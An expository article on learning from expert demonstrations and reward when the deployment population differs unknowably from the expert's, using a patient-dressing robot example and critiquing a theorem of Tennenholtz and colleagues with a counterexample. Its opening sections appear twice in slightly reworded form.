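# Learning from expert demonstrations and reward when the shift to deployment is unknown

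## The expert, the learner and the two environments

Imitation learning trains an agent on recordings of an expert at work, while reinforcement learning trains it on reward, a number it receives as it acts. Engineers often have both recordings and reward, but the recordings often come from a different environment than the one where the agent will be used.

A robot might, for example, have to learn to dress patients. Its makers have recordings of an experienced caregiver that show where the patient's arm and the sleeve were at each moment and what the caregiver did next. The recordings omit each patient's impairment, which the caregiver could see and allowed for. The clinic where the robot will work has a different mix of patients, perhaps more with tremor and fewer with stiffness, and nobody knows how different the mix is.

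*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studied this case in simulation. The patients varied in sex, size and impairment (limited movement, weakness or tremor), and in how much speed and pressure they would tolerate from the robot's touch. The "caregiver" was a computer policy, and the researchers deliberately skewed the mix of patients in its recordings. How often the robot got the sleeve to the hand depended heavily on the size of the skew. Outside a simulator, such information goes missing because privacy rules remove a field, a company starts logging a feature after it has collected the data, or nobody writes down what the human could see.

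### The decision problem

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The environment then gives a reward and moves to a next state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, weights a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$.

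A contextual Markov decision process adds one more variable, the context $x$. Each episode (one patient, one dressing) begins with a random draw of $x$, which then stays fixed until the episode ends. The context can affect the starting state, the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a,x)$ and the reward $r(s,a,x)$, so a good policy $\pi(a \mid s,x)$ has to take it into account. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward,

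$$v(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,x)\Big],$$

where the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards lie there.

The distribution $\rho_e(x)$ gives how often context $x$ occurs in the demonstrations, which are the expert's recorded states and actions. The distribution $\rho_o(x)$ gives how often $x$ occurs in the deployment environment, where the learner acts, earns reward and will be used. A context shift is a difference between these two distributions. Most of the theory also requires a support condition, which is that every context that occurs in deployment must also occur in the expert's environment. For example, if the caregiver never met a patient with tremor, the recordings don't show how to dress one.

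To compare a learner with an expert one needs a summary of behaviour, and the usual choice is the visitation distribution, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a \mid x) = \sum_{t\ge 0} w_t\,\Pr\big((s_t,a_t)=(s,a)\,\big|\,\pi,x\big),\qquad w_t=(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step of an episode carries 10% of the weight, the second 9%, the third 8.1%, and so on. Averaging over contexts gives $d^{\pi}_{\rho}(s,a)=\sum_x \rho(x)\,d^{\pi}(s,a\mid x)$. We can estimate this average for the expert under $\rho_e$ from the recordings, and for the learner under $\rho_o$ from its own episodes. The expert's average combines what the caregiver did for each kind of patient with how many of each kind there were, and we cannot separate the two directly from the recordings.

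The expert saw the context and, in the model of Tennenholtz and colleagues, acted optimally on it. The demonstrations contain states and actions but neither context nor reward, so the learner does not know which context the expert was responding to. In deployment, the learner sees the context, since the robot can examine the patient in front of it, and when reward is available it also finds out how well each attempt went.

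### What can differ between the two environments

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) sort distribution shifts by which part of the agent's interaction with its environment changed: the starting state, the agent's observation of a state, the way hardware or software carries out a policy, the transition probabilities, or the reward. They found that the ranking of learning methods varied with the part that changed, so a method that withstands one change may well fail under another.

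A context shift is a change in the starting state if the context counts as part of the state. If the context is left out, the same shift looks like a change in the physics. Suppose the caregiver's usual first pull snags the sleeve on half of patients with tremor and on a tenth of the others. The pull then snags 18% of the time in a clinic where 20% of patients have tremor, and 34% of the time where 60% do. An engineer who could not see the impairments would conclude that the physics had changed, although the chance of a snag is the same as before for any given patient.

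A dynamics shift is a real change of that sort. The same action in the same state, with the same patient, leads to each next state with different probabilities, perhaps because the second clinic's gowns are made of a stickier fabric. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) analyses a training and a test environment that differ only in their transition probabilities. If the expert visits entirely different states in the two environments, even unlimited demonstrations from the training environment do not determine what the expert would do in the test environment.

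Observations can shift even when the underlying environment does not. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with policies that act partly on proxy measurements, such as laboratory results that arrive late. A policy copied from an expert can predict the expert's choices accurately in the original setting and still fail when the link between the proxy and the patient's condition changes. The reward can also shift. One clinic may prioritize speed and the other comfort, and demonstrations without rewards have no label indicating which goal applies.

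Shifts can also hide one another. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 before the change and 0.3 after it, and the change also mirrors its camera. At the start, the camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so the agent can detect the change only by acting, when its movements appear mirrored.

### The shift a learner causes by its own errors

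Another mismatch arises even when the two environments are identical. The simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, treats the demonstrations as labelled examples and fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. When the policy makes a small mistake, it enters a state the expert would not have been in, where it has few examples to go on and is more likely to make another mistake, a process called compounding error. Wibowo and colleagues do not count this as a shift in the environment, since the environment has not changed.

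*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical account of how a cloned policy's errors compound. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's states, its extra loss over $T$ steps can reach $T^2\epsilon$, because an error at any step can cause errors at all later steps. With one error per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, the extra loss can reach 10, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only the step where it occurred.

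In their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the learner runs its current policy, and the expert then supplies the right action for each state the learner reached. The learner retrains on the data with these answers added, and the process repeats. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows as $uT\epsilon$, plus a constant, where $\epsilon$ is the error on the states the learner itself visits and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over straight afterwards. $u$ is small when the expert can recover within a few steps, but when one wrong action ruins the episode, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

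For more than a decade the usual lesson was that cloning scales badly with the length of the task, its horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the trouble came from the analysis and the choice of loss. They train by maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions, the standard logarithmic loss. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall in reward is at most

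$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ the most reward an episode can pay in total, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner chooses among. The horizon does not appear. With a million candidate policies, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 1,400 demonstrations bring the bound down to 0.1, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. The proof counts errors by whole episodes. Learner and expert travel together until the first time they disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is driving, and the step from the expert's states to the learner's costs nothing. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method can do better in general, even with an expert on call.

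For this result to hold, the set of policies must contain the expert's policy (realizability), and the set's complexity must not grow with the horizon. It typically doesn't grow when one network is used for every step. If each step needs its own policy, the dependence on the horizon returns and DAgger can help again. The comparison also depends on how data is counted. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts expert labels by state instead of by episode, and proves that a variant of DAgger then outperforms cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from.

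Work since 2024 has mostly examined the limits of these positive results. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed that when the learner's policies cannot represent the expert, the error of log-loss cloning can again grow with the horizon, and that no objective built from step-by-step losses, even an online one, avoids this. However, they measure success by closeness to the expert's behaviour. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue that such a measure can be too pessimistic, and give conditions under which querying the expert still earns high reward. In their language-model experiments, plain cloning matched the expert when the student could represent it, but fell well short when the student could not.

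Noise in the expert's actions can greatly increase the number of demonstrations a learner needs. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that if the expert takes a random wrong action a fraction $\eta$ of the time and the learner must match the noise-free expert, this number grows like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$ in the horizon $H$. At 10% noise, 50 extra steps multiply the number needed by about 190. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in the states the learner itself visits, the growth is only polynomial.

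Robots face a separate difficulty because their actions are continuous, and no finite sample can determine a continuous action exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that smooth, deterministic imitators can make errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. In their simulations, so did action chunking, in which the robot carries out several actions before its next observation.

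Yet compounding error may not be the main reason that chunking works in practice. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that compounding error mattered less than experts' use of memory and other information missing from the robot's input. Similarly, in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) report that DAgger brought real gains for assigning patients to physicians mainly when the expert had information that the learner lacked. The caregiver who could see the impairment had the same kind of advantage over the learner.

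If the dressing robot's policy class can represent the expert, more demonstrations reduce the learner's own errors, but they don't correct for a context shift, because another thousand recordings from the same clinic would have the same unknown mix of patients. DAgger is not an option either once the caregiver has gone and only the recordings remain, so the correction has to come from the reward.

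### What a guarantee can promise

A theorem about learning from demonstrations and reward can give one of three kinds of guarantee, so it helps to check which kind a given theorem provides.

One possible guarantee is that the learner ends at an optimal policy. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a convergence theorem of this kind for their method. By itself, this is a weak reason to collect demonstrations, because a reinforcement learner that explores enough can also reach an optimal policy from reward alone.

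A guarantee can be that the learner needs fewer interactions to reach its goal than the reward-only baseline, which is the same algorithm without demonstrations. Tennenholtz and colleagues say that their theorem does not settle this, and they offer experiments instead.

A third possible guarantee is that the learner never does worse than that baseline while it is learning, which is what a patient in the robot's first week would care about. I know of no reason to expect this guarantee to follow from the other two.

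## The expert, the learner and the two environments

Imitation learning trains an agent on recordings of an expert at work, while reinforcement learning trains it on reward, a number it receives as it acts. Engineers often have both recordings and reward, and the recordings often come from a different environment than the one where the agent will work.

Suppose a robot has to learn to dress patients, and its makers have recordings of an experienced caregiver. The recordings show where the patient's arm and the sleeve were at each moment and what the caregiver did next. They omit each patient's impairment, which the caregiver could see and allowed for. The clinic where the robot will work has a different mix of patients, perhaps with more tremor and less stiffness, and nobody knows how large the difference is.

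*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studied this case in simulation. The patients varied in gender, size, impairment (limited movement, weakness or tremor), and preferences about the speed and pressure of the robot's touch. The "caregiver" was a computer policy, and the researchers deliberately skewed the mix of patients in its recordings. The robot's success rate at getting the sleeve to the hand depended heavily on the size of the skew. Outside a simulator, such information goes missing for ordinary reasons. Privacy rules remove a field, a company starts logging a feature after it has collected the data, or nobody thought to write down what the human could see.

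### The decision problem

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The agent then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, weights a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$.

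A contextual Markov decision process adds one more variable, the context $x$. Each episode (one patient, one dressing) begins with a random draw of $x$, which then stays the same until the episode ends. The context can affect the starting state, the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a,x)$ and the reward $r(s,a,x)$, so a good policy $\pi(a \mid s,x)$ may have to take it into account. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward,

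$$v(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,x)\Big],$$

where the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards lie there.

The distribution $\rho_e(x)$ is how often context $x$ occurs in the demonstrations, which are the expert's recorded states and actions. The distribution $\rho_o(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs in the deployment environment, where the learner acts, earns reward and will eventually do its job. A context shift is a difference between the two. Most of the theory also needs a support condition, meaning that every context that occurs in deployment must occur in the expert's environment too. If the caregiver never met a patient with tremor, the recordings don't show how to dress one.

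To compare a learner with an expert one needs a summary of behaviour, and the usual choice is the visitation distribution, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a \mid x) = \sum_{t\ge 0} w_t\,\Pr\big((s_t,a_t)=(s,a)\,\big|\,\pi,x\big),\qquad w_t=(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step of an episode carries 10% of the weight, the second 9%, the third 8.1%, and so on. Averaging over contexts gives $d^{\pi}_{\rho}(s,a)=\sum_x \rho(x)\,d^{\pi}(s,a\mid x)$. We can estimate this average for the expert under $\rho_e$ from the recordings, and for the learner under $\rho_o$ from its own episodes. The expert's average combines what the caregiver did for each kind of patient with how many of each kind there were.

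The expert saw the context and, in the model of Tennenholtz and colleagues, acted optimally on it. The demonstrations record the expert's states and actions but not the context or the reward. The learner does see the context in deployment, since the robot can examine the patient in front of it, and with reward available it also finds out how well each attempt went.

### What can differ between the two environments

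"Distribution shift" covers several different changes. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) sort them by which part of the interaction changed: the starting state, the agent's observation of a state, how hardware or software carries out a policy, the transition probabilities, or the reward. They found that learning methods ranked differently depending on which part changed, so a method that withstands one change may well fail under another.

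A context shift is a change in the starting state if the state includes the context. Otherwise, it can look like a change in the physics. Suppose the caregiver's usual first pull snags the sleeve on half of patients with tremor and on a tenth of the others. The pull snags 18% of the time in a clinic where 20% of patients have tremor, and 34% of the time in one where 60% do. An engineer who could not see the impairments might conclude that the physics had changed, although the chance of a snag for any given patient is the same in both clinics.

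In a dynamics shift, the transition probabilities themselves change. Even with the same patient, the same action in the same state leads to each next state with a different probability, perhaps because the second clinic's gowns have a stickier fabric. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, analyse a training and a test environment that differ only in their transitions. If the expert visits entirely different states in the two, even unlimited demonstrations from the training environment do not determine what the expert would do in the test environment.

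Observations can shift even when the underlying world does not. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with policies that act partly on proxy measurements, such as delayed laboratory results. A policy copied from an expert can predict the expert's choices very well in the original setting and still fail when the relationship between the proxy and the patient's condition changes. The reward can also shift. One clinic may prioritize speed and the other comfort, and demonstrations without rewards are not labeled with the priority that applies.

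Two shifts can cancel each other out in the data. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, a change lowers an agent's probability of starting on the left from 0.7 to 0.3 and also mirrors its camera. The camera therefore shows "left" 70% of the time both before and after the change. The agent can't detect the change from its observations until it acts and its movements appear mirrored.

### The shift a learner causes by its own errors

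Another mismatch arises even when the two environments are identical. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, treats the demonstrations as labelled examples and fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. When the policy makes a small mistake, it ends up in a state the expert would not have been in. It has few examples there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, a problem called compounding error. Wibowo and colleagues do not count mismatches that come only from learning as distribution shifts, because the environment has not changed.

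*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical account of how a cloned policy's errors compound. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's states, its extra cost over $T$ steps can reach $T^2\epsilon$, because an error at any step can raise the cost of every later step. With one error per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, the extra cost can reach 10, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step.

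DAgger (dataset aggregation) runs the learner's current policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached, adds these answers to the data, retrains, and repeats. The extra cost then grows as $uT\epsilon$, plus a constant. Here $\epsilon$ is the error on states that the learner's own policies visit, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $u$ is small when the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as $T$ when one mistake ruins the episode, and DAgger then loses its advantage.

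For more than a decade the usual lesson was that cloning scales badly with the length of the task, its horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the trouble came from the choice of loss and the way of counting errors. They train by maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions, the standard logarithmic loss. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall in reward is at most

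$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ the most reward an episode can pay in total, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner chooses among. The horizon does not appear. With a million candidate policies, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 1,400 demonstrations bring the bound down to 0.1, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. The proof counts errors by whole episodes. Learner and expert travel together until the first time they disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is driving, and the step from the expert's states to the learner's costs nothing. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, an expert on call cannot improve on this in general.

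This result depends on two conditions. The set of policies must contain the expert's (realizability), and its complexity must not grow with the horizon, which is typically true when one network is used at every step. If each step needs its own policy, the dependence on the horizon returns and DAgger can help again. The comparison also depends on how one counts the data. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts expert labels by state instead of by episode, and proves that a variant of DAgger then beats cloning where mistakes are easy to recover from.

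Later work has mostly studied where these favourable results stop holding. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that when the learner's policies cannot represent the expert, the error of log-loss cloning can again grow with the horizon, and that no objective built from step-by-step losses, even an online one, avoids this. The experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), where the expert sees more than the learner, point to the same cause. But Rohatgi and colleagues measure success by closeness to the expert's behaviour. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, argue that this measure can be too pessimistic, and give conditions under which querying the expert still earns high reward. Their argument holds even for a one-step task, where errors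 cannot compound. In their language-model experiments, plain cloning matched the expert when the learner could represent it, and fell well short when the learner could not.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the expert departs at random from a good policy a fraction $\eta$ of the time, and the learner must match that policy without the noise, the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the horizon $H$, like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$. At 10% noise, 50 extra steps multiply the number by about 190. Querying the same noisy expert in the states the learner itself reaches makes the growth polynomial.

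Robots face a separate difficulty because their actions are continuous, and a learner cannot expect to reproduce them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that smooth, deterministic imitators can make errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. Action chunking, which means committing to several actions before observing again, also helped in their simulations.

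Yet compounding error may not be the main reason that chunking works in practice. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, found that compounding error mattered less than the experts' reliance on memory and other information missing from the robot's input. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, similarly found that when assigning patients to physicians, DAgger brought real gains mainly when the expert had information that the learner lacked. Both results involve the same gap in information as the earlier example of the caregiver who could see the impairment.

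If the dressing robot's policy class can represent a clean expert, more demonstrations reduce the robot's own errors. They don't correct for a context shift, because another thousand recordings from the same clinic would have the same unknown mix of patients. DAgger can't help either when the caregiver has gone and only the recordings remain, so the correction has to come from the reward.

### What a guarantee can promise

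Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that their method for learning from demonstrations and reward converges to an optimal policy. By itself, this guarantee is a weak reason to collect demonstrations, because a reinforcement learner that explores enough can also reach an optimal policy from reward alone.

A stronger guarantee would be that the learner needs fewer interactions than the reward-only baseline, which is the same algorithm without demonstrations. Tennenholtz and colleagues state that their theorem does not establish whether this holds, and they offer experiments instead.

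Patients in the robot's first week would care more about a promise that it never does worse than the baseline while it learns. Becoming optimal sooner does not guarantee this. A robot with demonstrations might become optimal after 12,000 dressings, when the baseline needs 20,000, yet fail twice as often as the baseline over the first 2,000. A robot that discards the demonstrations on the first day never does worse than the baseline, but it also gains nothing from them.

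Guarantees about what happens along the way are rarer. Goel and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for imitation without reward. Besides the demonstrations, their learner gets recordings of the states the expert passes through in the test environment, but not the expert's actions. It keeps a small set of policies that all fit the demonstrations, follows one of them, and halts at the first state where any of the others disagrees with it. Until then, its expected cost is only slightly higher than the expert's, and in the training environment it rarely halts. However, the guarantee is relative to the expert, and a robot that halts may leave a patient half dressed.

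### A two-context example

The smallest example with every element of the problem comes from Tennenholtz and colleagues. There are two contexts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two actions, $b$ and $c$. Every episode starts in state $A$. In either context, action $b$ always leads to state $B$ and action $c$ to state $C$, and the agent stays there for the rest of the episode. In context $x_1$, state $B$ gives a reward of 1 per step and $C$ gives none, so $b$ is the right action. In $x_2$ the rewards are swapped, so the right action is $c$.

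In the clinic, $x_1$ might be a patient who cannot lift an arm, $x_2$ a patient with a tremor, and $b$ and $c$ two ways of holding the sleeve. The expert looks at the patient and always chooses correctly. The expert then keeps playing $b$ in $B$ or $c$ in $C$, although the action no longer makes a difference. A recording is either $A, b, B, b, \ldots$ or $A, c, C, c, \ldots$, and does not include which patient it was. The share of the expert's patients with context $x_1$ was $\rho_e(x_1)$. The learner does not know this share, which may differ from the share $\rho_o(x_1)$ among the patients the learner will meet.

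## Checking whether the demonstrations can be imitated without a reward

It makes sense to check how well imitation works without a reward before adding one. Behaviour cloning does badly in the two-context example because the recordings omit the context, so a clone treats every patient alike. Suppose the recordings show action $b$ in 70% of episodes, 70% of deployment patients have context $x_1$, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Choosing correctly every time earns 0.9, since the reward starts at the second step. A clone that plays $b$ with probability 0.7 for every patient earns 0.52, while always playing $b$ would earn 0.63.

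Tennenholtz and colleagues use distribution matching instead. Their learner observes the context in deployment, so it can look for a policy $\pi(a \mid s,x)$ that treats patients differently depending on their context and whose visitation distribution, averaged over the patients in deployment, equals that of the recordings. In practice, they train a neural network to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the expert's, and train the learner to remove the differences the network finds. If the mix of patients is the same in the recordings and in deployment, the expert's own policy matches the recorded distribution. Other policies may match it too, and the learner cannot choose between them without a reward.

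### The policies that fit the demonstrations

Let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy. The ambiguity set contains every deterministic policy whose visitation distribution in deployment equals that of the demonstrations:

$$\Upsilon_{\pi^*}=\big\{\pi \text{ deterministic}:\; d^{\pi}_{\rho_o}(s,a)=d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_e}(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s,a\big\}.$$

In the two-context example, a deterministic policy is defined by its first action in each context, so there are four policies. If there is no shift and 70% of patients have $x_1$, the right policy plays $b$ in 70% of episodes. The swapped policy, which plays $c$ in $x_1$ and $b$ in $x_2$, plays $b in 30% of episodes, and the other two policies play $b$ always or never. Only the right policy matches the recordings, so imitation succeeds. If half of the patients have $x_1$ instead, the swapped policy also matches the recordings but earns nothing.

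Without a shift, Theorem 1 of Tennenholtz and colleagues implies that recordings cannot narrow the choice beyond the ambiguity set, however many there are and even if the transition probabilities are known perfectly. The set stays the same whichever member is taken as the expert. For each member other than the expert's policy, there is also a reward function that makes this member optimal and the expert's policy suboptimal. The proof uses a reward of 1 for the member's actions and 0 for all others. This works only if the two policies differ in some state that the member reaches, which the proof implicitly assumes.

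What should a learner do with several candidates? Proposition 1 analyses the mean policy, which averages the members of the set according to how often each visits a state:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s,x)=\sum_{\pi\in\Upsilon_{\pi^*}} w_{\pi}(s,x)\,\pi(a\mid s,x).$$

The weight $w_{\pi}(s,x)$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$ when the context is $x$, divided by the sum of these shares over all members of the set. If a fraction $\alpha^*$ of the members are optimal and $v^*$ is the optimal value, then

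$$v(\bar\pi)\;\ge\;\alpha^* v^*+(1-\alpha^*)\min_{\pi\in\Upsilon_{\pi^*}}v(\pi).$$

With two equally common contexts, the set has one optimal member and one that earns nothing. The mean policy flips a coin for each patient and earns 0.45, which equals the bound. A robot could earn the same without seeing any recordings by always playing $b$.

The bound can also be far too low. Suppose a one-step task has five equally common kinds of patient, each needing a different one of five holds. Any one-to-one assignment of holds to kinds of patient fits the recordings, so the set has 120 members, only one of which is right. The bound guarantees 1/120 of the optimum, but the mean policy earns 1/5, because most of the wrong assignments are right for some patients. In any case, a learner without reward doesn't know $\alpha^*$.

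Tennenholtz and colleagues find the members by searching in rounds. Each round looks for a policy that is close to the demonstrations, with a small bonus for being far from the policies already found. The search stops when it returns a policy for the second time. If the set is finite and the bonus is small enough, the search finds every member, one per round. With five kinds of patient this takes 120 rounds, and with ten it would take 3.6 million.

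### How an unknown shift can ruin imitation

Now suppose the two mixes of patients may differ, and nobody knows the expert's mix. The recordings again show $b$ in 70% of episodes. Their visitation distribution is 0.07 for playing $b$ in state $A$, 0.03 for playing $c$ in state $A$, 0.63 for state $B$ and 0.27 for state $C$.

These numbers could come from an expert who follows the right policy when 70% of the patients have $x_1$, or from one who follows the swapped policy when 30% do, because the second expert plays $b$ for the other 70%. The recordings contain neither contexts nor rewards, so both explanations fit equally well however many recordings there are. The swapped policy would be optimal if the rewards were reversed. Under the actual rewards it earns zero in each context, so it is the worst possible policy for any mix of patients in deployment.

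That proves Theorem 2 for this example. The general version assumes that there are at least as many contexts as actions and that the context does not affect the transitions. Under these assumptions, there are always two expert policies that can produce identical recordings, each optimal for one of two reward functions and as bad as possible for the other.

A learner that matches the recordings anyway fits them perfectly in all three cases below, but its reward depends on the patients it meets. If 70% have $x_1$, only the right policy matches. If 30% have $x_1$, only the swapped policy matches, and the learner gets no reward. If half have $x_1$, no deterministic policy matches, but many randomised ones do, and their values range from 0.18 to 0.72.

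The theorem shows that hard cases exist, but imitation can still succeed in others. Suppose every recording showed $b$ and the support condition held. The expert would then have met every kind of patient that occurs in deployment and played $b$ for each, so always playing $b$ would be safe under any shift. The recorded states may also contain information about the context, which the theorem rules out by assuming that transitions don't depend on the context. A tremor, for instance, would probably show in how the patient's arm moves.

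Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the hard case in RecSim, a simulator of people using a recommender system. The learner picked slates of 10 documents for users with 20 hidden features, such as interests and personality. An optimal policy with access to all the features produced 100 demonstrations. In the expert's population, each feature followed a bell-like (Beta) distribution, and the averages rose from about 0.27 for the first feature to 0.71 for the last. The shift strength $\beta$ set how far the deployment population differed from the expert's. At $\beta=0$ the two populations were the same, and at $\beta=1$ the order of the averages was reversed.

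Without a shift, the imitator reached an optimal score. Its performance fell as $\beta$ rose, and at $\beta=1$ its policy was catastrophic, although it was optimal by the imitator's own measure. The researchers averaged five runs per setting. They chose the Beta distributions to produce severe shifts and note that these are not necessarily realistic users. The sweep therefore shows that the failure can happen in a fairly rich simulator, but it doesn't estimate how often real populations differ enough to cause it.

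### When the reward does not depend on the context

The two candidate rewards in the proof of Theorem 2 both depend on the context. Theorem 3 covers rewards that don't, so $r(s,a,x)=r(s,a)$ and the context can affect only where episodes start and what actions lead to. According to Theorem 3, every policy in the ambiguity set is then optimal in deployment under the support condition, whatever the shift. This would be very useful because many tasks have a fixed goal and varying obstacles, but the last step of the proof appears to fail.

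The proof concludes that a policy matching the demonstrations is optimal in the expert's environment, but this does not follow. If the reward depends only on states and actions, a policy's value depends only on its visitation distribution. A matching policy therefore earns in deployment what the expert earned on average in its own environment, which is the most any policy could earn there. This equality gives the matching policy's value under the deployment mix of contexts, and its value under the expert's mix may be lower. The proof then applies a correct lemma, that a policy optimal for the expert's mix is optimal for any mix that satisfies the support condition, without having shown that the matching policy is optimal for the expert's mix.

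A small counterexample has three contexts and two actions. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, another gives 0, and the agent stays in whichever it reaches first. The context affects only where each action leads, not the reward in each state.

| Context | $b$ leads to reward | $c$ leads to reward | Share in demonstrations | Share in deployment | Expert plays | Matching policy plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
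| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | $b$ | $b$ |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | $b$ | $c$ |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | $c$ | either |

The expert is optimal, since no action in $x_3$ would earn a reward. The support condition holds because both deployment contexts occur in the demonstrations. Half of the recorded episodes start with $b$ and end in the rewarded state, while the other half start with $c$ and end in the unrewarded state. A learner that plays $b$ in $x_1$ and $c$ in $x_2$ produces the same actions and final states in the same proportions in deployment, so it belongs to the ambiguity set. With $\gamma=0.9$ it earns 0.45. The best policy plays $b$ in both contexts and earns 0.9, but it never visits the unrewarded state, so it is outside the ambiguity set and a learner that requires a perfect match has to reject it.

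What survives of the theorem is the first half of its proof. Let $v^*(x)$ be the best value achievable in context $x$. With a context-free reward, every policy in the ambiguity set earns $\sum_x\rho_e(x)\,v^*(x)$, the expert's average return in the expert's own environment. It falls short of the deployment optimum by

$$\sum_x\big(\rho_o(x)-\rho_e(x)\big)\,v^*(x).$$

The formula is zero when there is no shift or when the best achievable value is the same in every context. It is positive when the expert's patients were harder than the learner's. For example, a caregiver who succeeded with 60% of a difficult group would teach the robot to succeed with 60% of an easier group, even if 90% were possible. The formula is negative when the learner's patients are harder. The ambiguity set must then be empty, because no policy can beat the optimum.

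The theorem would hold if the learner matched the demonstrations under the expert's mix of contexts instead of its own. But that requires knowing $\rho_e$, which is unknown.

The faulty step is in the 2021 preprint. In the abstract published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022, Tennenholtz and colleagues still claim both possibility and impossibility results for imitation under arbitrary shift. The counterexample applies to any version of the theorem with these assumptions.

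Theorem 6 has the same problem. It extends Theorem 3 to rewards that depend a little on the context. Suppose that the reward in context $x$ is always within $\epsilon(x)$ of some common reward $r_0(s,a)$. According to the theorem, a policy in the ambiguity set loses at most $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_o}[\epsilon]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_e}[\epsilon]$ compared with the optimum, or $2\epsilon$ if $\epsilon$ is the same everywhere. In the counterexample $\epsilon$ is zero, yet the policy loses half the optimum. The proof compares the learner in deployment with the expert in the expert's environment, so the correct bound is

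$$v(\pi)\;\ge\;\sum_x\rho_e(x)\,v^*(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_o}[\epsilon]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_e}[\epsilon].$$

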